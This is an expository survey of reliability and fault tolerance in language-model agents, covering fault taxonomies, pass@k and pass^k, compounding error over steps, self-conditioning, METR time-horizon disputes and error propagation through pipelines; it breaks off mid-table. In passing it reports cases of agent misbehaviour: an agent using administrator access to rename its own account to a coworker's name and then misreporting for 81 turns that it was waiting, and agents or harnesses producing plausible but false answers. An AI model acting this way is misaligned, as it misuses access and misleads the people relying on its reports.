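# Reliability and fault tolerance in language-model agents built from several components

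## What an agent pipeline is made of and what counts as a failure

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process paperwork. Besides the model, an agent usually contains parts that read documents, search databases and act on other systems, and each can go wrong in its own way. In engineering, reliability means continuity of correct service, and fault tolerance means avoiding service failures despite faults inside the system. Both ideas come from the study of hardware and conventional software and apply only partly to agents.

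### The parts of an agent, and one run without trouble

A language model takes in text, and often images, and writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context is everything it can draw on while writing: the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of earlier work. The context window is the limit on how much context the model can hold at once. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how a model recalls facts from its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows.

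A model on its own can only write. To look something up or change something, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then writes another call or a final answer. This cycle is the agent loop, and each model decision or tool call in it is a step. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) count the harness as part of the agent, and their findings support this. In 25 of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents, they found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

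An agent pipeline is a chain of modules that a task passes through. Perception turns raw input into data, retrieval fetches what the agent needs to know, reasoning decides what to do, and action changes something outside the agent. A single model may fill more than one of these roles.

A furniture supplier sends an invoice-paying agent a scanned invoice for 40 chairs at $120 each, $4,800 in all. Perception converts the image into a record with the supplier's name, the purchase order number, the quantity, the price, the total and the bank account. Retrieval uses the order number to fetch the purchase order from the company's database, together with the payment policy. Reasoning compares the record, the order and the policy, finds that they agree, and outputs a decision to pay $4,800 to that account. Action receives the decision, calls the bank's payment service and returns a confirmation.

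Businesses do divide the work this way. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate components for capturing invoices from PDFs or images, validating them against purchase orders, and executing payments. Real matching is also harder than in the example. In a task from *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, six invoices must match purchase orders and delivery receipts line by line, and one of the receipts changes while the agent is working.

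Each module has a characteristic fault. The perception module can misread a digit, turning an order for 40 chairs into one for 49. The retrieval module can return an old version of an order that the buyer has since amended. The reasoning module can have the right documents but miss a line in one of them. The action module can send a payment and lose the connection before the confirmation arrives, so the agent cannot tell whether the payment went through.

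*TRACE* (2026) describes a case that combines two of these faults. An agent handles a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm by following an outdated written procedure. Current policy requires the procurement department to review anything above $25,000. The supplier's database record carries a flag for such a review, and the purchase order lists procurement approval as pending. Every lookup works, but the old procedure does not mention the flag, so the agent ignores it, sees that the amounts agree, and concludes that the invoice matches.

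*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) sorts faults in agent software by component and counts 59 in interpreting inputs, 67 in context and memory, and 86 in reasoning and control. Of those 86, 48 arose at the connection to the model provider, such as rejected calls or overflowing context windows, and 38 arose in managing the agent's lifecycle and state. These faults are in the software around the model, so the counts don't measure how often a model with good information makes a bad decision.

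### Fault, wrong state and failure

People often use "error" for the misread digit, the wrong number in the agent's record and the wrong payment alike. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, or presumed cause, of an error, such as the misread digit. The term "error" is reserved for the resulting wrong state inside the system, such as the wrong number in the record. A failure occurs when the service the user receives departs from correct service, as with the wrong payment.

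Whether a wrong state leads to a failure depends on how much redundancy the system has and whether anything uses the wrong part of the state. If the perception module reads 49 chairs instead of 40, comparing its reading with the purchase order exposes the mistake. If it misreads the bank account number and no other module has a copy, the payment goes to the wrong account. If it misreads the supplier's fax number, the mistake probably has no effect.

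The scheme applies to each module as well as to the whole pipeline. A perception module that passes on a wrong quantity has failed. Its failure is an external fault for the module that receives the quantity, and it produces a new wrong state there. The cause of an incorrect payment may therefore lie several modules upstream of where somebody notices it. Used alone, "failure" will mean that the whole task ends with a wrong result or no result.

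An agent's closing message is poor evidence of whether it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's statement that "Your flight has been booked" from the outcome that matters, which is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, compares the database at the end of each conversation with the state it should be in. The paper acknowledges that a correct database is necessary for success but may not be sufficient, since an agent might process a return without asking the customer for the confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

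An agent may also stop without completing its task. If an invoice agent cannot read a scan and passes it to a clerk, it has not paid the invoice, but its owner may well prefer this to a guess. Wang and colleagues treat such a stop as a safe ending, distinct from completing the task, provided that the specification allows it. The owner therefore has to decide in advance which invoices the agent may hand over, because otherwise an agent that handed over every invoice would look perfectly safe.

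### Kinds of fault and kinds of call

A loud fault produces an error message, such as a timeout or a "not found" reply. A silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) gives two examples of silent faults: a tool that reports success without having changed anything, and a tool that returns an out-of-date snapshot. In older work, Avižienis and colleagues make almost the same distinction between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures, but they use "silent failure" to mean that a component delivers nothing at all.

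Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault goes away by itself, and a permanent one stays until somebody repairs it. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, cross this distinction with the one between loud and silent, which gives four cases. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Loud | The order database times out once and answers the next call | The database has moved, and every call returns "not found" |
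| Silent | One call returns an old copy of the order, the next a current one | The policy document is out of date and gives the same wrong threshold at every reading |

An agent can recover from a transient fault by retrying. If the fault is permanent, the agent needs to use a different tool, or stop in an orderly way if there is no other tool. An agent must detect a silent fault before it can recover, and if that fault is also permanent, retrying returns the same wrong answer and makes it seem correct.

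Calls also come in two kinds, blocking and non-blocking. The agent waits for the result of a blocking call before it takes its next step. After a non-blocking call it carries on immediately, which saves time, but it does not know whether the call worked until the result arrives. An agent can easily mistake an acknowledgement for a result. In the invoice task of *AGIBenchmark*, the first posting returns only the status "submitted", and the agent has to look in the ledger to find out what happened.

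### Why average accuracy is not reliability

Suppose two invoice agents each get 90% of a large test set right. Agent A fails on every handwritten invoice, which is one in ten, and on nothing else. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice. The owner of agent A can send handwritten invoices to a clerk and leave the rest unchecked, but the owner of agent B has to check everything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the general argument that accuracy does not distinguish predictable failures from random ones that occur at the same rate, or a harmless formatting slip from a deleted file. They propose measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures separately from accuracy.

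Two simple measures already tell agents A and B apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced for work such as customer service, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

For agent B, p is 0.9 on every invoice. Over eight attempts, pass@8 is 1 − 0.1^8, or 99.999999%, while pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. At least one success is all but certain, and eight out of eight is less likely than not. For agent A both figures are 90%, because both measures are averages over tasks: eight attempts at a typed invoice all succeed, and eight attempts at a handwritten one all fail. The average accuracy was the same for both agents, and the gap between pass@8 and pass^8 is what exposes the randomness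 of agent B. (The same multiplication of chances applies to the successive steps within a single attempt.)

The right measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where consistency is essential. A programmer with a good set of tests can have an agent write eight versions of a program and keep one that passes. Consistency is essential when an agent pays invoices, because each attempt can send money.

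Estimating pass^k requires repeated runs of the same task. If a task succeeds in c of n trials, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain only successes, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten trials, nine of the 45 possible groups of eight avoid the failed trial, so the estimate of pass^8 for that task is 20%. Substituting the observed 90% for p in p^k would give 43%, but this method overstates the true value on average. Both estimates are very rough with only ten trials of one task, so the benchmark averages over many tasks.

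### How agents differ from ordinary software

Unlike most conventional programs, which can also have random faults, agents often do different things when they receive the same input twice. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks and found that two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The most consistent model reached 84.4% and the least consistent ones 41.7%. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks, and the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next token. The tools' timing and behaviour may add more randomness. A reported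 improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise. The apparent effect of a single fault may be noise too, unless the experimenter has also repeated the runs without that fault.

An agent's output can also be plausible but wrong, because a model given bad input still writes fluent text. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal-assistant agent in which a logging bug saved a web server's error page in place of the news meant for the model. The model wrote an industry analysis about a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the user received it as a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible", since the model turned an obvious fault into one the user had no sign of. Wu counts four such incidents among 22 in eight weeks, all in one system that Wu also operates, so they show that this happens but are weak evidence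 of how often it happens elsewhere. The usual safeguards for stored data do not help much because, as Wang and colleagues point out, an integrity check can confirm that an item is intact but not that it is true.

Finally, an agent can improvise. A conventional program that meets an obstacle stops or follows a branch that a programmer wrote for it. An agent whose order database is down may look for the order in the company's email, which could be the right thing to do. But improvisation undermines protections that assume a fixed program. The model writes each request afresh, so a second request for the same payment may differ from the first, and software that detects duplicates by comparing requests may let it through.

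An agent that continues after a problem can also do more harm than one that stops. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different coworker, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The failure did not start with a tool returning a wrong value. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have cleared its mistaken belief, but the account would have kept its new name.

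## How small error rates compound over many steps

Suppose that the invoice agent's perception module handles 98% of invoices correctly, retrieval 95%, reasoning 97% and action 99%. The chance that all four handle the same invoice correctly is

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.894,

or 89.4%, which is worse than the weakest module on its own. The chance of getting through ten invoices without a mistake is 0.894^10, or about 33%.

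### The product rule and the horizon formula

If a task has n steps that succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of completing it is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, or p^n when every step has the same probability p. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) state the rule in this second form in *The Six Sigma Agent*, on the condition that errors at different steps are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing the task is 90.4% for ten steps, 36.6% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. The rule also assumes that no later step can repair an error.

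When errors are rare, the chance of failure is close to the sum of the separate error rates. For this agent, the sum is 2 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 11%, and the exact figure is 10.6%. The components with the largest error rates therefore have the most room for improvement. Halving retrieval's error rate would raise the agent's success rate by about 2.4 percentage points, while a perfect action module would add only 0.9.

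Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the rule round and ask how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a flawless record falls to a chosen level s. They call this number the horizon length, H. If p^H = s, taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake | Steps with a 90% chance of no mistake |
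|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When per-step accuracy p is close to 100%, the horizon is inversely proportional to the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. For s = 50%, the horizon is about 0.69/(1 − p) steps. The same gain in accuracy therefore extends the horizon far more when a model is already accurate. A gain of 0.9 points extends the 50% horizon from 6.6 steps to 7.3 if accuracy starts at 90%, but from 69 steps to 693 if it starts at 99%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that single-step tests can make progress look slow while the tasks that models can complete are getting much longer.

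The formula gives shorter error-free runs when the work has to be right nearly every time. The invoice agent has an even chance of handling about six invoices without a mistake, but its chance of handling even one correctly is below 90%. For a 90% chance of handling ten correctly, each of its modules would need to be about 99.7% accurate.

### Overlapping errors and repairs

If the owner measures each module only on invoices that the earlier modules handled correctly, the product of the modules' success rates is exact for one invoice, even if errors aren't independent. If the figures come from separate tests of each module, the result depends on whether the errors fall on the same invoices. If poor scans caused all the errors, the better modules might fail only on invoices that retrieval also gets wrong, and the agent would handle 95% correctly. If no invoice ever had two errors, it would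 handle 89% correctly. Independence therefore makes little difference within one invoice.

Whether errors are independent can greatly affect the success rate over ten invoices. If an agent misreads every invoice from 10.6% of suppliers and makes no other mistakes, it processes 89.4% of ten-invoice batches from a single supplier without error, compared with 33% if each invoice had an independent 10.6% chance of being misread.

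The other assumption, that any error is fatal, makes the rule underestimate the success rate of an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes, for instance by rereading a scan that doesn't match the purchase order. If the agent repaired four out of five errors in every module before they did any damage, and introduced no new ones, its success rate would rise to 97.8% for one invoice and 80% for ten in a row. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy does not account for such self-correction.

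### When earlier mistakes lead to new ones

The horizon formula also assumes that accuracy per step is constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption on a task that required no planning or outside knowledge, so that models could fail only in carrying it out. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. The models came from the open Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

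All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would take 69 turns to fall that far. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers when each was tested separately, so the difficulty seems to lie in keeping a total up to date while doing both.

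The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from new mistakes, which the models made at a growing rate.

Accuracy may have fallen because a long context is harder to use whatever it contains, or because mistakes in the context lead to more mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of the totals would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After an entirely correct history, accuracy was still below its starting value, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose. They call this second effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model tends to make more mistakes when its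 context contains its own earlier ones. They suggest that it occurs because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error.

Larger models stayed accurate over more turns, but they were no better at handling errors in their history. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy dropped as the researchers added errors to it.

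The most effective remedy the researchers tried was using thinking models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct one. Their training may have led them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The software also removes their earlier reasoning from the context after each turn, which may weaken the influence of earlier turns. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was not enough. Gemma3 models that did so still self-conditioned, making more errors when their history contained errors.

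Prompting Gemma3 models to verify the previous total at every turn improved their accuracy at first, but the extra text filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly gained from self-checking, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes in the checks. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only marginally. Shortening the context helped considerably, and accuracy lasted longer when fewer recent turns stayed in the context. This remedy suits a running total unusually well because the model needs only the latest total, but an invoice agent that dropped its early steps might lose the payment policy.

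Self-conditioning matters for agents that could otherwise recover from an error. If the first error is already fatal, later errors don't change the outcome. Self-conditioning is also one reason why a retry that keeps the failed attempt in the context may do worse than a fresh start.

It is less clear how common self-conditioning is in real agents. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the experiment because they looked for descriptions of repeated mistakes and had no corrected histories for comparison. Agents built on thinking models may avoid the simple form of the effect, but the evidence for that comes from one model family and one task.

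Thinking also let models complete longer chains in a single reply. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could not add more than six numbers in one go with 80% accuracy. Among the thinking models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

### Reliability on longer tasks

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured how success falls with task length on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by the time a person would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times with a standard agent loop.

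| Time a person would need | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| More than 120 minutes | 52.1% |

All ten models did worse on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but a model's success rate on short tasks poorly predicted the size of its drop. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 74.7% on the shortest tasks to 54.5% on the longest, while Qwen3 30B fell from 75.8% to 34.3%.

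Scores fell much more with task length in software engineering than in document processing. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the average software engineering score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the average document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues point out that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a programming task of the same length may need 15 to 25. The number of steps is therefore a better basis for estimating an invoice agent's reliability than the time a clerk would take.

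Most of the paper's own results contradict its claim that reliability falls faster than the product rule predicts. The paper treats a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as equivalent to four short ones. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the rule predicts that it would succeed on 0.758^4, or 33%, of the longer ones, and it managed only 22.2%. But eight of the ten models did better than the rule predicts. Mistral Small 3.2, for instance, reached 62.6%, compared with a prediction of 29.5%. The longer tasks also take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and using six instead of four would lower the predictions further. The agents may have repaired some of their errors, or the longer tasks may have contained fewer difficult steps than their length suggests. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

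### The dispute over the failure rate within a task

A similar problem has caused a longer argument about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works. The data come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR has agents attempt software tasks, times human experts on most of the same tasks, and fits a curve of agent success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

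The time horizons of the strongest models are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements, adding far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the figures for how long the tasks take humans could also move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would hardly change estimates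 of how fast horizons double.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's early data could be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent would then have a half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps, and it lets the 50% horizon be converted to the horizon at any other reliability. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

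Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of working until time t without failing is exp(−(t/λ)^k). The scale λ sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape k sets how its failure rate changes. The rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant rate. Most models had a k of about 0.6. Humans had a k of about 0.37, which would mean that people who get through the early part of a task are especially likely to finish it.

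The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a large effect far from it. For an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about half a minute. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He therefore calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

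### How a mix of easy and hard tasks imitates a falling rate

A falling curve of this kind can appear even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task but only a 50% chance for a hard one. The failure rate is constant within each task.

| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
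|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 hours | 81.0% | 25.0% | 53.0% | 24.3% |
| 3 hours | 72.9% | 12.5% | 42.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 hours | 65.6% | 6.3% | 35.9% | 15.9% |

The agent gradually stops succeeding on hard tasks, and by four hours more than nine in ten of its successes are on easy ones. As a result, its failure rate appears to halve over the four hours if only the averages are considered.

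Task difficulty varies widely in METR's data. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had an even chance of success on every task, only about 3% of the tasks would have produced six identical outcomes. Difficulty also rises unevenly with the time a task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

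Ord mentioned the effect of mixed difficulty in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if a Weibull curve fitted across tasks of different length has k = 0.6, k within each task could be 0.6 or anything higher, depending on the mix of difficulties. The failure rate within tasks could therefore be falling, constant or rising. METR's curve is ambiguous in the same way, however precisely it is measured. Hamilton's fit therefore does not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

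Running each task more than once supplies some of the missing information. In the example, the chance that two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², or 53%. If all one-hour tasks were equally difficult, it would be 0.7², or 49%. A single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 53% of the time, because with a constant failure rate two separate hours are as risky as two consecutive ones. If the rate fell during a task, the second hour would be safer than the first, so two one-hour runs would both succeed less often than one two-hour run would, and if the rate rose, more often. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run of length 2^(1/k) × t succeeds, so comparing pairs of runs with longer single runs gives k.

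The method requires independent runs and the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. On those assumptions, Zhao reanalysed METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling rate, though this does not prove that the rate never falls. For the strongest models, much of the analysis suggested a rising rate. In the newer of two data sets, the main analysis suggested a rising rate for nine of ten models, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would take.

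### The prefix assumption and the four experiments

Even a clear result from repeated runs would depend on the assumption that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. For the invoice agent, the first ten invoices in a batch of 40 would have to be as easy as a batch of ten. This assumption could fail if the agent loads all 40 scans into its context at the start. Data that record only whether each task succeeded will usually not reveal the problem, because as long as success falls with length, an analyst can fit one declining curve to the results and interpret it as a single process that runs for longer.

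The tasks used by Khanal and colleagues show a hint of this problem. GLM-4.5 Air, one of the models they tested, failed before completing the first part in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They take this as a sign that one error leads to another, but it could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start or have larger first parts.

Zhao tested the assumption directly in four preregistered experiments, fixing the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data. Zhao kept the dated plans but did not deposit them with an outside registry. The model received a starting value and two lists of numbers. At each step it had to multiply the previous result by the next number in one list and add the next number in the other. A 24-step task was identical to the first 24 steps of a 48-step task, so Zhao could compare the same steps at both lengths. Each experiment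 used 100 new chains of calculations, with eight runs at each length.

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points on the same steps. The second experiment repeated the comparison at two settings for the randomness of the model's output, and accuracy dropped by 14.0 and 12.8 points. In the third, it dropped by 9.5 points. The fourth used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with tasks of 48 and 96 steps, and accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer task. Both models reasoned before answering, so reasoning does not fully prevent the drop.

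The longer lists in the prompt accounted for much of the drop in accuracy. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the lists for 48 steps but asked for only 24 results, accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with the shorter lists, although the prompt was only 144 tokens longer. Asking Qwen3-8B for more results from the same lists made little difference. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more results accounted for much of the rest. The models also wrote more reasoning when the lists were longer, so the experiments cannot separate errors caused by the lookup from errors caused by the extra reasoning.

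Zhao also compared the two halves of the same long runs, which doesn't require the prefix assumption. In all four experiments, the failure rate rose in the second half of at least some chains. Steps were also harder in longer tasks. The experiments covered two open models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of either effect in agents is unknown. But they show that the prefix assumption can fail, and without it the apparent rise in METR's data could simply mean that longer tasks are harder from their first step.

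Splitting the task removed most of the penalty. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, its failure rate returned to the level of a short task. Similarly, the owner of the invoice agent could start each invoice in a fresh context instead of running a batch of 40 in one. This works only if whatever the agent carries over is correct, because starting from a wrong value gives a wrong result no matter how reliable the remaining steps are.

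## How a wrong value travels from one module to the next

Suppose the perception module misreads the furniture supplier's invoice and records a total of $4,900 instead of $4,800. The fault is silent because the record is well-formed, but at this point it is easy to detect. The same record lists 40 chairs at $120 each, which comes to $4,800, and the scan shows the correct total.

The retrieval module then fetches the purchase order for $4,800 and the payment policy. Both documents are correct, but suppose the policy lets the company pay up to 3% more than the order to cover delivery. The reasoning module compares the wrong total of $4,900 with the order and decides to pay it because the difference of $100, or 2.1%, is within the delivery allowance. A clerk who compared this decision with the order and the policy would approve it. Only the scan or the line items would reveal the mistake, and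 the action module receives neither. It pays $4,900, and the bank's confirmation matches the decision.

A wrong value can pass unchanged from module to module while each one passes on less of the evidence against it. It can also gather apparent support. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. A procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units. The planning agent then receives both the forecast and the confirmation that materials are on their way, which look like two pieces of evidence but come from one misread chart. The planning agent books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. The example doesn't show how often this happens.

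### Where faults begin

An early fault can affect more modules than a late one. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced errors through a chain of three models answering multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor received the planner's output and gave its own answer, and a critic received both and gave the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions from three tests. The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8% for Gemini on programming questions to 40.5% for GPT-4o on standardised exam questions.

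Barrak concludes that the vast majority of unrecoverable failures start with the planner, but the method for assigning blame almost guarantees this result. Barrak attributes a failure to the planner whenever all three models answer wrongly, even when the question was too hard for all of them.

Barrak's figures also show that later models corrected many early errors. On the exam questions, GPT-4o gave 213 wrong answers in 526 turns as planner, but the two pipelines it started ended with only 84 wrong answers, so the later models corrected at least 129 of the 213. They could work out the answer afresh because every model received the original question as well as the earlier answers. The action module in the invoice example cannot do this because it never receives the scan.

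Other researchers have classified the causes of failure by reading the records of failed runs. *AgentDebug* divides errors among memory, reflection (the agent's assessment of its own progress), planning, action and system-level operations, and describes how one root-cause error spreads through later decisions until the task fails. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) divides 104 failures from 204 runs among planning, execution and the final response. One of its planning faults is a plausible plan that exceeds what the later agents can do, which becomes visible only when one of them fails to carry it out.

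In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sorted the failures of systems of cooperating agents into 14 kinds in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. They developed this taxonomy, called MAST, from 150 records, and their annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their full collection has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven software frameworks. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an analysis of more than 200 records with MAST put 41.8% of failures in the design group, 36.9% in misalignment and 21.3% in verification.

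None of these three schemes has perception or retrieval as a main category, so the owner of an invoice agent cannot use them to learn how often failures start with a misread scan or an outdated order. Finding the origin of a failure is also slow work. *AgentRx* annotated 115 failed runs by hand, marking the critical step in each, to create a test for software that finds this step automatically.

*Aegis* (2025) counts failures in which the agent already had the information it needed but misused it. With GPT-4.1, these made up 88% of failures on retail tasks, 75% on airline tasks, 60% on file-system tasks and 33% on customer-relationship tasks. The model could process the same tool output or apply the same rule correctly when the researchers presented it in isolation, so they attribute the failures to distraction by other material in the context. Checking only that retrieval had returned the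 right documents would not have prevented these failures.

### How errors become harder to detect

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a four-stage pipeline, so they knew where each error began. Every stage used GPT-4o-mini. A researcher extracted figures from companies' financial filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the report for internal consistency. Each stage after the first received only the previous stage's text, so the reviewer could not see the filings.

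A program altered two or three figures in the researcher's output for each of 140 questions about the filings, 346 figures in all. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Singh and Pawar give an example in which a cost of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis.

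Two methods were then used to check the output of every stage for the planted errors. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the correct figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference answers and extracts from the filings.

| Output examined | Errors GPT-4o detected | Errors the comparison detected | Errors at least one detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
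| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
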